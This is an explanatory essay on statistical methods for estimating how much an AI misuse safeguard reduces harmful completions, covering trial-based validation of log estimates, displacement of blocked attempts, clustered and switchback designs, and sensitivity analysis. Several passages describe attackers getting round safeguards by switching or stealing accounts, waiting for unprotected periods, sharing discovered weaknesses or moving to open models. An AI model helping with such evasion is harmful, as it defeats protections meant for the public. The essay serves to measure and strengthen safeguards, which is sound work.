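*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial can reveal bias in an observational estimate but cannot show that the bias is absent or small for everyone, even within the trial's range. Showing that requires an assumption about the shape of the bias.

They assume the first three premises: the trial is properly randomised, people with the same covariates have the same potential outcomes in both datasets, and the gap comes from hidden confounding. Like Kallus and colleagues, they work with the correction τ(x) − ω(x), the true effect minus the difference in the observational data, which they write as Δ(x). The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for Δ(x) and can then test in either of two directions.

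In a *falsification test*, the null hypothesis is that Δ(x) is within the limits for practically everyone, and the analyst looks for evidence against it. In a *validation test*, the null hypothesis is that Δ(x) is outside the limits for some group, and the analyst tries to reject it. Regulators use validation tests when they approve a generic drug, because the manufacturer has to show that it works nearly as well as the original. A developer who wants to rely on corrected logs similarly has to show that Δ(x) is within the limits for practically everyone.

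Fawkes and colleagues prove that no useful validation test exists in their setting. However large the trial, a test that certifies biased estimates at most 5% of the time will also certify unbiased ones at most 5% of the time. A test that ignored the data and certified estimates at random 5% of the time would do just as well.

The proof adds a narrow spike to the correction. Take a world P in which the bias is within the limits for everyone. Choose a very small region of the covariates, and let R be a world in which everybody is inside that region and the treatment has the most extreme effect possible. Now mix the two:

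Q = (1 − 1/n) P + (1/n) R.

If the region is small enough, nearly everyone in it in the mixed world comes from R, so the bias there exceeds the limits. Yet only one observation in n comes from R. With a trial of 2,000 requests and n = 2 million, the chance of any given test result differs between P and Q by at most 0.1 percentage points. The test may wrongly certify the estimates in Q at most 5% of the time, so it can correctly certify them in P at most 5.1% of the time. A larger trial doesn't help because one can always choose a larger n and a narrower spike.

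A narrow trial can still falsify the assumption that DiD is unbiased, because some biases are broad enough to show up within the trial. In the running example, the estimated bias of +4 had a 95% interval from −2 to +10, so the trial could not reject the hypothesis that DiD is unbiased in chat. With the same estimate, a trial four times as large would give an interval from about +0.9 to +7.1 and reject that hypothesis. But any falsification test will miss some biases, so passing one is only weak reassurance. Similarly, Fawkes and colleagues show that when the strength of confounding is summarised in one number, a trial can set a lower limit on it but not a useful upper limit.

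The theorem concerns only the bias at every value of the covariates. A very narrow spike in the bias hardly affects its average, so a chat trial can still put ordinary limits on DiD's *average* bias among people like its participants. The proof also relies on continuous covariates, which can always be divided into smaller regions. If the only covariate is whether an account has earlier flags, and the trial has a thousand requests from each group, there is no smaller region where the trial could miss a spike.

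Spikes matter when a group is rare in the trial and common elsewhere. Suppose one in 20,000 of the testers' requests has the format that a certain kind of automated software produces. A trial of 2,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of containing none. If 5% of API requests have this format, and DiD's bias for them is 100 per 1,000 larger than the analyst assumes, the estimate for the API will be wrong by 5 per 1,000. A numerical summary of each request's text, which Kireyev used, has many dimensions in which such groups could go unnoticed.

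### Assuming that the bias is smooth

To rule out spikes, the analyst has to assume that the logs' bias is similar for similar users. Fawkes and colleagues do this with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. The trial data then give a precise estimate of the correction for users similar to the participants, and the kernel determines how informative those data are about everyone else.

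Like Kallus and colleagues, Fawkes and colleagues first subtract ω(x) from noisy estimates of the effect in the trial. They then fit a Gaussian process to these differences, rather than the linear function Kallus and colleagues use, and add a second Gaussian process to account for the noise. This gives an estimated correction for every x, with an interval around it. They prove that suitably wide intervals will, with high probability, contain the true effect for everyone in the observational data at once, including people outside the trial's range. The proof assumes that the correction is a draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, that there is a limit on how steeply it can change, and that errors in the outcomes follow a normal distribution. A single harmful completion is a yes-or-no event, so the last assumption could hold only approximately, for instance after the analyst grouped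 many requests.

Outside the trial's range, the estimated correction depends mostly on the kernel. With common kernels, the correlation fades with distance, so the estimate shrinks towards zero and its interval widens to match the analyst's uncertainty before the trial. This is more honest than carrying over +4 with no extra uncertainty, but it requires a measure of distance between chat and the API, which a chat trial can't provide.

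In a simplified version of the running example, suppose the analyst initially expects the bias in each product to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The trial then measures a bias of +4 in chat, with a standard error of 3. The table shows the API estimate under different assumed correlations between the two biases, ignoring the small sampling error in the API's own DiD estimate.

| Assumed correlation | Effect in the API | 95% interval |
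|---|---|---|
| 1 (same bias in both products) | −18.9 | −24.0 to −13.9 |
| 0.5 | −17.5 | −26.3 to −8.6 |
| 0 (unrelated biases) | −16.0 | −25.8 to −6.2 |

The first estimate is −18.9 rather than −20 because the method treats part of the measured +4 as chance. The correlation is the analyst's guess, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 widens the interval by about three quarters.

The intervals can be too narrow even when the assumptions hold. Fawkes and colleagues simulated data with ten covariates and a trial of 1,000 people, and drew the correction from a Gaussian process so that the smoothness assumption would be true. The method's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time. In a second test, which used real covariates from a trial of an infant health programme and simulated outcomes, coverage was 83%. The proof applies to wider intervals than these.

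### A case where excluded patients seemed to benefit equally

A study of the diabetes drug empagliflozin is more encouraging about people whom a trial left out. The EMPA-REG trial had found that the drug reduced deaths, but it admitted only people with established cardiovascular disease. *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* (Ryan, Keogh and colleagues, 2026) used British records to compare 13,239 people who started empagliflozin with 49,264 who started another type of diabetes drug. The trial would have excluded 83.2% of the empagliflozin group.

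After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, the hazard ratio for death was 0.76 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.83). Among people eligible for the trial, the estimate from the records met all the criteria they had set in advance for agreement with the trial. They also found no evidence that the effect differed between eligible and ineligible people (p = 0.27), and concluded that both groups benefit.

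The results show little bias inside the overlap and a similar effect outside it, as a defender of the correction would hope. But the estimate for ineligible people comes only from the records, so it is right only if the bias is also small for them. The p-value of 0.27 means that the test didn't find a difference, which, as Fawkes and colleagues explain, doesn't show that there is none. A real difference in the effect could also go unnoticed if the bias differed by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

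Frailty could plausibly cause such a bias, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it directly. Dementia was six times as common among people who started the other drugs (2.4% against 0.4%), which suggests that doctors tended not to give empagliflozin to their frailest patients. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit only if it were associated with both the choice of drug and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.98. They thought such a factor unlikely, but a weaker one could still explain part of the benefit.

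The nearest randomised evidence Ryan and colleagues cite is a meta-analysis of seven trials in people with a low or medium burden of cardiovascular disease. Its hazard ratio was 0.67, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.63. This is consistent with the estimate from the records, but also with no benefit or a substantial increase in deaths. They may well be right about ineligible patients, but the trials are too small to confirm it.

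In the pembrolizumab study, the comparison with the trial was enough to show that the records were unreliable for that question. In the empagliflozin study, a successful comparison made the records more credible for eligible patients, but relying on them for the other 83.2% required a further judgment about medicine. Someone who knows how the drug works and how doctors prescribe it can make that judgment with some confidence. Much less is known about how attackers behave in chat and in the API, and attackers deliberately change their methods.

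### Whether anyone has done this for an AI safeguard

No published study appears to have used a randomised trial to correct a log-based estimate of an AI safeguard's effect. Existing work mostly compares versions of a safeguard on a fixed set of prompts. For example, Hu and colleagues tested whether a system should block a flagged response or rewrite it. Rewriting let through most of the traffic that blocking would have stopped, and users saw the same number of harmful responses under both methods. They note that these equal counts don't rule out a difference between the methods.

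The closest work on AI is the study by Williams and colleagues, although it forecasts misbehaviour by new models and doesn't estimate what a safeguard prevents. One method it tested resembles a bias correction. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on deliberately difficult prompts to the rates in real use (both on a logarithmic scale), then used the line to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. This applies a relationship between a narrow test and deployment to a new case, much as a developer would apply the bias from chat to the API. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the real rate better than this method for six of the nine kinds.

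Replay did less well against a simpler baseline, the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. It beat that baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. The researchers could discover this because they fixed their predictions before looking at the production results.

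## Users who respond to the safeguard or affect one another

*Interference* occurs when one user's outcome depends on whether other users have the safeguard. Every estimate so far requires that there be no interference, but some is likely because people who want harmful output have a reason to seek access without the safeguard.

Let Y(a, p) be the outcome for an account with safeguard status a when a share p of all accounts has the safeguard. The effect of protecting one more account is

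E[Y(1, p)] − E[Y(0, p)],

and the effect of protecting every account is

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)].

Researchers who study online platforms call the effect of protecting everyone the *global treatment effect*. Columbia Business School describes it as the metric most companies care about when deciding whether to release a feature to all users. Without interference, p makes no difference and the two effects are equal.

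### When half of the blocked attempts move

Suppose a developer gives the safeguard to a random half of chat accounts, so there is no confounding. Without the safeguard, each half would produce 36 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests. The safeguard blocks 18 of the 36, but 9 of the 18 blocked attempts move to unprotected accounts and succeed there. The protected half then produces 18 harmful completions and the unprotected half produces 36 + 9 = 45.

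An analyst who compares the protected and unprotected halves gets 18 − 45 = −27. If every account were protected, blocked attempts could not move to unprotected ones, so the full rollout's effect is −18. The average over all accounts has fallen only from 36 to 31.5. Someone who doubled that fall of 4.5, because half of the accounts had the safeguard, would predict that a full rollout's effect is −9. The same partial rollout can make the full one look much better or much worse than it is.

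The size of the error depends on the protected share. In the table, the other assumptions stay the same, and the denominator is the number of risky requests each group would have sent anyway.

| Share protected | Protected accounts | Unprotected accounts | Difference | Change in the average over all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 37 | −19 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 18 | 45 | −27 | −4.5 |
| 90% | 18 | 117 | −99 | −8.1 |
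| 100% | 18 | none | none | −18 |

The jump in the last column is exaggerated, because unprotected accounts would get harder to find as they became rarer. But the general pattern is plausible, and it means the last few unprotected accounts can matter a great deal.

Correcting the logs with a chat trial can therefore make the API estimate worse. Suppose the true effect of a full rollout is −18 in both products, trends are parallel, and the developer has protected half of chat accounts and a tenth of API accounts. DiD gives −27 in chat and −19 in the API. A trial whose testers cannot change accounts gives −18, so the analyst measures a bias of −9 in chat and subtracts it from the API estimate. The result is −10, much further from the true effect than the uncorrected −19. The constant-bias assumption fails even though attackers behave identically in both products, because the bias depends on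 the share of accounts protected.

In the running example, harm among unprotected chat accounts rose from 20 to 24 after the rollout. If displacement caused the whole rise, harm among protected accounts would have stayed at 40 without the safeguard, and the safeguard's effect on them would be −10 instead of the DiD estimate of −14. The gap between the logs and the trial would then grow from 4 to 8.

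If attempts were otherwise steady, displacement cannot explain the larger rise in the API, from 30 to 40. The harm rate in protected API accounts fell by 6, and those accounts sent a tenth of the requests, so moving all of that harm to the other API accounts would raise their rate by only 0.7. Also moving all the harm that disappeared from protected chat accounts would bring the rise to about 4.4.

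### How users respond

Blocked users may open other accounts or use ones they already have. The logs then overstate the effect of a full rollout, as in the example. A trial that ties each tester to one account avoids this error but can't show how much a partial rollout achieves. If testers can use accounts in both arms, the trial has the same bias as the logs.

Developers seem to take this possibility seriously. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and also blocked new registrations. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a customer's stolen API key for about three weeks. The logs would record such traffic under the customer's account, with that account's product, history and flags, so adjusting for those covariates could make the estimate worse. Neither report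 gives the share of blocked users who came back.

Users can also share weaknesses they find in the safeguard. A trial with few testers, or a rollout to few accounts, gives people little chance to find one. Testers of Anthropic's final system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a trial with 2,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding one, while a deployment with a million attempts would yield about five. Ordinary users are less skilled than red-teamers, but once one person publishes a weakness, others can exploit it. Both the trial and the early logs will therefore tend to overstate the lasting effect of a full rollout. But the developer also learns from the extra attempts and could improve the safeguard enough to reverse that bias.

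The two kinds of interference fit into one equation. The difference between protected and unprotected accounts during a partial rollout is

full effect − {E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(1, p)]} − {E[Y(0, p)] − E[Y(0, 0)]}.

The first bracket is the change in protected accounts' harm as the rollout is completed, and the second is the harm that the rollout has already moved to unprotected accounts. In the example, these were 0 and 9. If wider use of the safeguard also led to discoveries that added 3 harmful completions per 1,000 to protected accounts, the full effect would be −15, but the comparison would still give −15 − 3 − 9 = −27.

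Misuse can also move to another company's model or to an open model that people run themselves. The developer may correctly measure less harm on its own service, but estimates from both the logs and the trial will overstate the harm prevented overall. The error depends on how useful the alternative is. If 9 of the 18 blocked attempts succeed on another model with answers 60% as useful, the safeguard prevents the equivalent of 18 − 5.4 = 12.6 harmful completions.

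Attackers have alternatives. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The agency attributed their lower cost largely to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also said the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new.

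This is evidence that people use open models and resold access for attacks, but not that safeguards led them to do so. They may have chosen open models for the price, or may never have tried a protected one. Resold access is even harder to interpret because it may lead back to the developer's own model through someone else's account. To measure displacement, an analyst would need to know what the same people would have done without the safeguard, which can't be learned from attack counts.

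Anthropic's misuse report is similarly ambiguous. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), all the cases it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the newer Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on the newer models may have stopped attackers or led them to use older models instead. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, six months into the period covered, and Anthropic selected the cases for being notable, so we can't infer from them how often attackers switched models.

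Legitimate users may also respond to a refusal by rewording the question, giving up, or telling colleagues not to bother asking. Only the effect on colleagues is interference in the strict sense, but all three responses distort the figures. A red-team trial doesn't capture these responses because its testers have no legitimate work to do. The logs understate the safeguard's burden on legitimate users, since a doctor who has stopped asking about pathogens no longer generates refusals. The refusal rate could therefore fall for months without the safeguard becoming more accurate. These responses also change the number of risky requests, which can bias the estimated benefit in either direction.

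### The changing denominator

A safeguard can change both how many risky requests people send and how many end in harm, so the denominator of harm per risky request is also an outcome of the safeguard. The table gives invented results for the same group of accounts.

| What happens | Risky requests | Harmful completions | Harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 36 | 36 |
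| The safeguard deters half of all risky requests, harmful and legitimate alike, and blocks nothing else | 500 | 18 | 36 |
| The safeguard stops 14 harmful completions and drives away 400 legitimate requests | 600 | 22 | 36.7 |
| The safeguard stops no harm, and users reword and resend 400 legitimate requests | 1,400 | 36 | 25.7 |

Judging by the rate, only the useless safeguard in the last row appears to work. In the second row, the safeguard halves harm by deterring people, but the rate doesn't change. Dividing by all incoming requests instead of the answers users see doesn't fix this, because the incoming requests themselves changed.

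A better denominator is one that the safeguard can't affect, such as the number of accounts that existed on the day of the rollout. The analyst counts harmful completions per 1,000 of those accounts, including any that later send nothing. Medical statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis, because it keeps everyone in their originally assigned group. Suppose the protected chat accounts in the running example sent 1,000 risky requests before the rollout and 800 after it. Their rate of harmful completions fell from 40 to 30 per 1,000 risky requests, a drop of 25%, but the number of harmful completions fell from 40 to 24, a drop of 40%.

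Counting per account gives a noisy estimate, because most accounts never send a risky request and the rate is therefore low. An attacker who moves to a new account will also look like one who gave up, unless the developer can link the accounts. To combine the per-account estimate with a trial's effect per risky request, the analyst must also estimate how the number of requests changed.

### Randomising linked accounts together

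If attempts move mostly between accounts that belong to the same person or organisation, the developer can group those accounts and switch the safeguard on or off for each group. In the example with half of chat protected, the comparison was wrong by 9 per 1,000. If four in five of the moving attempts stayed within their group, they would fail because the safeguard would be on there too. Only 1.8 per 1,000 would reach unprotected groups, and the comparison would give −19.8 instead of −27.

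The best evidence that this can work comes from Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) studied an experiment that charged higher platform fees on some listings than on others. Guests put off by a higher price may book a cheaper listing nearby that is in the comparison group. The fee then appears to reduce bookings by more than it would if every listing had it, just as displaced misuse makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

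To measure this error, the researchers used search data to group listings that the same guests tended to consider. In a random quarter of the groups, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same fee policy. The estimated loss of bookings was 19.76% smaller with grouped assignment, a statistically significant difference. The true error was probably larger, since some guests would have switched to listings in other groups.

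This measures the displacement of bookings, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how many attackers change accounts. But a developer could use the same method by randomising some accounts individually and others in linked groups, then comparing the two estimates.

The developer would first need to know how users affect one another. Holtz and colleagues found that, over a month, only 13.3% of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area and 21.3% viewed a listing there. They concluded that hosts were unlikely to be influencing one another much, and that competition for guests was the more likely cause of interference. For a safeguard, grouping accounts by owner would account for people who change accounts, but not for strangers who exchange information on a forum.

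The main cost is precision. For groups of equal size m, with a correlation ρ between the outcomes of accounts in the same group, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 accounts per group and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 3.45 times as large, so a standard error of 3 becomes about 5.6.

Detecting interference can require a lot of data, as an earlier version of the Airbnb study shows. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) also tested a new algorithm for suggesting prices, which many hosts ignored. The researchers estimated that interference accounted for 54% of the effect found by assigning listings individually, but the difference between the designs wasn't statistically significant. They calculated that even with 4.6 million listings, the experiment could have detected only extremely severe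 interference. A safeguard against rare misuse changes the outcome for a much smaller share of accounts, so displacement could be even harder to detect this way.

### Randomising periods of time

When the developer can't tell which accounts are linked, it can switch the safeguard on or off for everyone at once, choosing at random for each day or week. Platform researchers call this a *switchback experiment*. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a fare algorithm by treating a whole city as one unit. Nobody can move to an unprotected account while the safeguard is on, and the analyst doesn't need to know who affects whom.

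But attackers can wait for an unprotected week, shifting their attempts over time instead of between accounts. If half of the attempts blocked in a protected week return in an unprotected one, and the two kinds of week are equally common, the rates are again 18 and 45 and the comparison again gives −27. Holtz and colleagues describe this kind of *carry-over* as a problem for Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book. They add that switching can make a service inconsistent for its users.

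Using longer periods or discarding data from just after each switch reduces carry-over. Both leave less data, which is already limited because a year contains only 52 weeks, however many requests the service handles. Information about a weakness lasts longer than any practical period, so a discovery made in one protected week will affect all later protected weeks. The developer also has to leave everyone unprotected some of the time.

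### Varying the protected share

Neither design shows how the effect changes as a rollout expands. To measure this, a *saturation design* randomly assigns each group of linked accounts a share to protect, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly chooses which of its accounts to protect. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes the simpler designs as special cases. Randomising individual accounts within groups gives every group the same share, and randomising whole groups uses only 0% and 100%.

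The analyst can then estimate each part of the equation for a partial rollout. Comparing groups at 100% with groups at 0% gives the full effect. Comparing unprotected accounts in half-protected groups with accounts in fully unprotected groups gives the displacement, which is 45 − 36 = 9 in the example if all of it stays within the group. Comparing protected accounts across groups with different protected shares shows whether the safeguard gets weaker as more people face it.

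Getting this extra information makes the comparison between 0% and 100% less precise. If the developer divides its groups equally among five shares, only two fifths of them are at 0% or 100%, so the standard error of that comparison is about 1.6 times what it would be if all of them were. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) reports large gains over a saturation design in one economic setting, so a developer with good data on how its accounts are connected may be able to improve on this design.

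The design also depends on the groups being isolated, and *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) notes that estimates become inaccurate when they aren't. If displaced attempts spread evenly over all the groups, they will raise the rate among unprotected accounts equally in every group, and the analyst will find no displacement. Attempts are most likely to cross between groups through new accounts, because the developer has no history linking those accounts to old ones. The developer could protect every new account from the first day and randomise only among existing ones, which would remove the easiest destination for blocked users. The data would still omit their attempts on other companies' models.

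## Bounding the remaining error and designing a better trial

A trial confined to chat can't prove that DiD's bias in the API is small, so any single estimate for all users depends partly on a guess about that bias. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst reports the estimated effect over a stated range of biases and works out how large a bias would change a decision. The developer can then narrow the range by randomising the safeguard among users the first trial left out.

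### The effect as a function of the bias

Let b be DiD's bias in the API. DiD gave −16 there, so the true effect is −16 − b. If the trial is right about chat, then

effect on all users = 0.4 × (−18) + 0.6 × (−16 − b) = −16.8 − 0.6b.

Suppose the developer thinks the safeguard is worth its refusals only if it prevents at least 10 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests. The effect shrinks to this threshold of −10 when b is about −11.3, and to zero when b is −28.

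Those values are hard to judge until the analyst works out what behaviour they imply. Under the DiD assumption, harm among protected API accounts would have risen from 50 to 60 without the safeguard. With a bias of b, it would have risen to 60 + b.

| Bias in the API (b) | Protected API accounts without the safeguard | Effect in the API | Effect on all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (same as in chat) | 50 → 64 | −20 | −19.2 |
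| 0 | 50 → 60 | −16 | −16.8 |
| −11.3 | 50 → 48.7 | −4.7 | −10 |
| −16 | 50 → 44 | 0 | −7.2 |
| −20 | 50 → 40 | +4 | −4.8 |
| −28 | 50 → 32 | +12 | 0 |

The last row is very unlikely because it requires the safeguard to cause harm in the API and the riskier accounts to have become safer than the others, which stood at 40. Regression to the mean can close the gap between the groups but not reverse it, so it can't push b below −20 on its own. If the chat trial is right, we can therefore be fairly confident that the safeguard does some good overall.

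We can't be as confident that the safeguard prevents 10 per 1,000. A bias of −11.3 would put the estimate at −10, and that requires only 57% of the earlier gap to have closed by itself, which could easily happen if staff chose accounts after one bad month. Sampling error reduces the margin further. With standard errors of 3 for the trial and 0.5 for DiD, the 95% interval extends 2.4 either side of the estimate, so a bias of −7.3 is enough for it to include −10.

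*Improve Sensitivity Analysis Synthesizing Randomized Clinical Trials With Limited Overlap* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the population in the same way. It uses the trial for people who met the trial's entry criteria, and observational data with a limit on the hidden confounding for everyone else. Its example compares a traditional Chinese medicine with losartan, a standard drug for high blood pressure. The trial admitted only people aged 60 or younger with grade I hypertension, which ruled out 1,160 of the 3,000 patients in the observational data.

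To set the limit, they used patients' initial blood pressure as a guide to how strong a hidden confounder might be. The observational data alone gave a range of −3.55 to 4.96 mmHg for the difference between the treatments, and adding the trial narrowed it to −2.61 to 3.31 mmHg. All of the remaining width comes from the patients the trial excluded, because it provided no information about them. They make up 39% of the population, so the range for them alone must be about 15 mmHg wide.

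### Judging the bias against recorded covariates

The analyst still has to decide which values of b are realistic. One guide is how much the bias varies between groups inside the trial. In chat, it was +6 for flagged accounts and +2 for the others, a difference of 4. If the API's bias differs from chat's average of +4 by at most 4, b is between 0 and +8, and the effect on all users is between −16.8 and −21.6. For the effect to shrink to −10, the API's bias would have to differ from chat's average by 15.3, almost four times the difference between the two groups.

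This comparison assumes that changing product matters no more than changing flag status, which the chat trial can't test. A flag describes an account's past behaviour, whereas the API differs from chat in its customers, its software and perhaps how staff chose the accounts to protect. Developers presumably record the features they expect to matter most, but attackers have an incentive to avoid whatever is recorded. Unrecorded features may therefore matter as much as recorded ones, even though it would be reasonable to expect them to matter less in a study of patients.

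The comparison is also noisy. If the trial's overall standard error is 3 and the two groups are the same size, the difference between their biases has a standard error of about 6. The measured difference of 4 is therefore compatible with a true difference anywhere from −8 to +16. If the difference were 16, b could be as low as −12, and the effect on all users would then be −9.6.

### Sensitivity methods published in 2026

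Several recent methods replace b with a parameter that may be easier to judge. Two concern generalizing from trial participants to other people, so they apply to the transported estimate of −15.6.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, let the outcomes of people with the same covariates differ between the trial and the target population. Their parameter Λ limits how many times more or less common any outcome can be in the target. For a rare yes-or-no outcome such as a harmful completion, each arm's rate can be up to Λ times higher or lower than the trial implies. The transported rates were 31.2 without the safeguard and 15.6 with it, so the effect must be between

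15.6/Λ − 31.2Λ and 15.6Λ − 31.2/Λ.

With Λ = 1.2, the range is −24.4 to −7.3. It first includes zero at the tipping point, Λ = √2, or about 1.41. The logs suggest a minimum for Λ. Flags predict a rate of 28 in the API before the rollout. If a tenth of the API's requests came from the accounts about to get the safeguard, the actual rate was 32, so Λ must be at least 1.14 there.

These bounds are pessimistic for a safeguard because they allow the harm rate to rise in one arm while it falls in the other. If API users are just more persistent, harm will probably be higher both with and without the safeguard. If both rates rise by the same factor, the benefit grows and can't change sign.

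A larger trial doesn't solve the problem. In one simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, an unrecorded factor made the trial's result misleading for the target population. When they increased the trial from 200 to 5,000 people, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from about 50% to under 10%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, trace the error to a single unrecorded factor:

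error = how much the factor changes the effect × how much more common it is in the target.

Suppose the safeguard prevents 10 fewer harmful completions per 1,000 for accounts whose software automatically resends blocked requests than for other accounts. If these accounts' share of risky requests is 40 percentage points higher in deployment than in the trial, the error is 10 × 0.4 = 4 per 1,000, so the effect on all users is −11.6 instead of −15.6.

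The analyst can judge whether an error of that size is realistic by hiding a recorded covariate and seeing how much the estimate moves. Ignoring flags changes it from −15.6 to −18, a shift of 2.4. An unrecorded factor would need to shift the estimate 2.3 times as far to bring it to −10, and 6.5 times as far to bring it to zero.

The paper makes this comparison with a *robustness value*, which multiplies the shares of variation in the effect and in trial participation that a factor explains. The error grows only with the square root of that product, so the same error ratio of 6.5 becomes a product ratio of 42. In the paper's illustration, a factor "twice as strong" as age would reverse the conclusion, but it would cause only about 1.4 times as much error as age does. Developers should report the ratio of errors, because the ratio of products makes a result look more robust than it is.

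Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, deal with the logs instead. They show that the size of DiD's bias from a hidden factor is

alignment × trend × selection × scale.

*Trend* measures how well the factor predicts changes in the outcome among untreated people, and *selection* measures how strongly the factor influences who gets the treatment. *Alignment* is the correlation between those two influences. *Scale*, which the analyst can estimate, converts the result into the outcome's units. Alignment and trend can't exceed 1, but selection has no upper limit, so the analyst always has to make a judgment about selection.

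For example, suppose the change in harm has a standard deviation of 60 per 1,000 across unprotected API accounts, and protected accounts have similar recorded covariates. By this formula, a hidden factor could produce a bias of 11.3 only if it explained at least 17% of the variation in either the change in harm or the odds of being protected.

The paper's main example is the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment in the United States. DiD estimated that increases in 2007 reduced employment by 3.66%. A hidden factor that explained less than 4.38% of the variation in both employment trends and treatment odds couldn't make that result statistically insignificant. But the two groups of counties had already diverged by 3.8% in 2006, before the increases, and a repeat of that divergence would account for the whole estimate. A factor as strong as region could overturn the result if its alignment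 were 1 but not if it were 0.3, and nobody can measure this correlation.

Mao, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding*, allow both for an effect that differs between the trial and the target and for confounding in the observational data. Their parameter Γ limits how far hidden factors can change a person's odds of treatment. For each Γ, the method chooses the difference between trial and target that fits best under the worst confounding that Γ allows.

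They applied it to HIV treatment, using data on 367 women from a trial and 429 from an observational cohort. The outcome was the number of CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood.

| Model for outcomes and treatment | No difference between trial and target | Γ = 1 | Γ = 3 | Γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38.3 | 30.3 | −0.7 | −30.7 |
| Random forest | 36.1 | 35.8 | 25.7 | 15.0 |

At Γ = 3, the treatment seems useless under one model and clearly beneficial under the other. These figures are estimates, not bounds, so the true effect could be smaller than even a low value. Mao and colleagues regard the negative values as too conservative because earlier clinical evidence favours the treatment. A developer with a new safeguard would have no such evidence.

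*Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion* (Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses a correlation between 0 and 1 to control how much the observational data can influence the result. At 0 the analysis uses only the trial, and at 1 it treats the observational data as unconfounded. At a correlation of r, the variance is at least 1 − r² times the trial-only variance, however large the logs are. If the chat trial has a standard error of 3 and the correlation is 0.9, the standard error would stay above 1.3.

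Most of these methods require the trial to include people like everyone in the target population.

| Method | What the analyst varies | Result | Can it cover groups the trial excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Hidden confounding among excluded people | Range | Yes |
| Asiaee and colleagues (outcome shift) | Λ | Range | No |
| Asiaee and colleagues (omitted variable) | Strength and imbalance of one factor | Range | Only if they share recorded covariates with participants |
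| Wang and colleagues | Alignment, trend and selection | Range for treated people | Yes, because it uses no trial |
| Mao and colleagues | Γ | Single estimate | No |
| Dimitriou and colleagues | Correlation | Estimate with an interval | No |

The most suitable approach for the API is to use the trial for chat, as Jiang and colleagues would, and to set a range for b using Wang and colleagues' formula.

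### A small trial in the API

The developer can avoid most of this by testing the safeguard in the API. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the trial's size, so if outcomes vary equally in both products, an API trial with a standard error of 5 needs (3/5)² = 36% as many requests as the chat trial. At chat's rates of harm, that is about 4,200 independent requests, compared with 11,600. The standard error for all users would be

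√[(0.4 × 3)² + (0.6 × 5)²] = 3.2.

| Design | Total trial size (chat trial = 100) | Standard error for all users | Assumption about DiD in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat trial, uncorrected DiD for the API | 100 | 1.2 | No bias |
| Chat trial, DiD corrected by the bias in chat | 100 | 3.0 | Same bias as in chat |
| Chat trial plus a small API trial | 136 | 3.2 | None |
| One trial, 40% chat and 60% API | 100 | 3.0 | None |

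The correction is only slightly more precise than the small API trial, and it requires the constant-bias assumption. The developer would have done better to divide the original trial between the products in proportion to their risky requests (last row). That would have given a standard error of 3.0 with the same number of requests and without the assumption.

The small API trial is much less useful for checking the correction. The estimated difference between the two products' biases would have a standard error of 5.9, so the trial would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 11.5. A developer who runs such a trial should use its result directly for the API, and shouldn't treat agreement with the corrected logs as proof that the correction works.

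An API trial must also reproduce the ways API use differs from other use, such as automation. If testers typed requests by hand, the trial would not capture the effect of software that resends a blocked request fifty times. Even a well-designed trial would involve paid testers, so the developer would have to assume that real API users respond to the safeguard as the testers do.

### Randomising the rollout

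Randomising real accounts removes the need to assume parallel trends. Developers often release a safeguard in stages anyway, and they can choose at random which accounts get it first. Until the last stage, the accounts still waiting provide a fair comparison. Every account gets the safeguard eventually, and the only drawback is that some risky accounts wait longer than they otherwise would.

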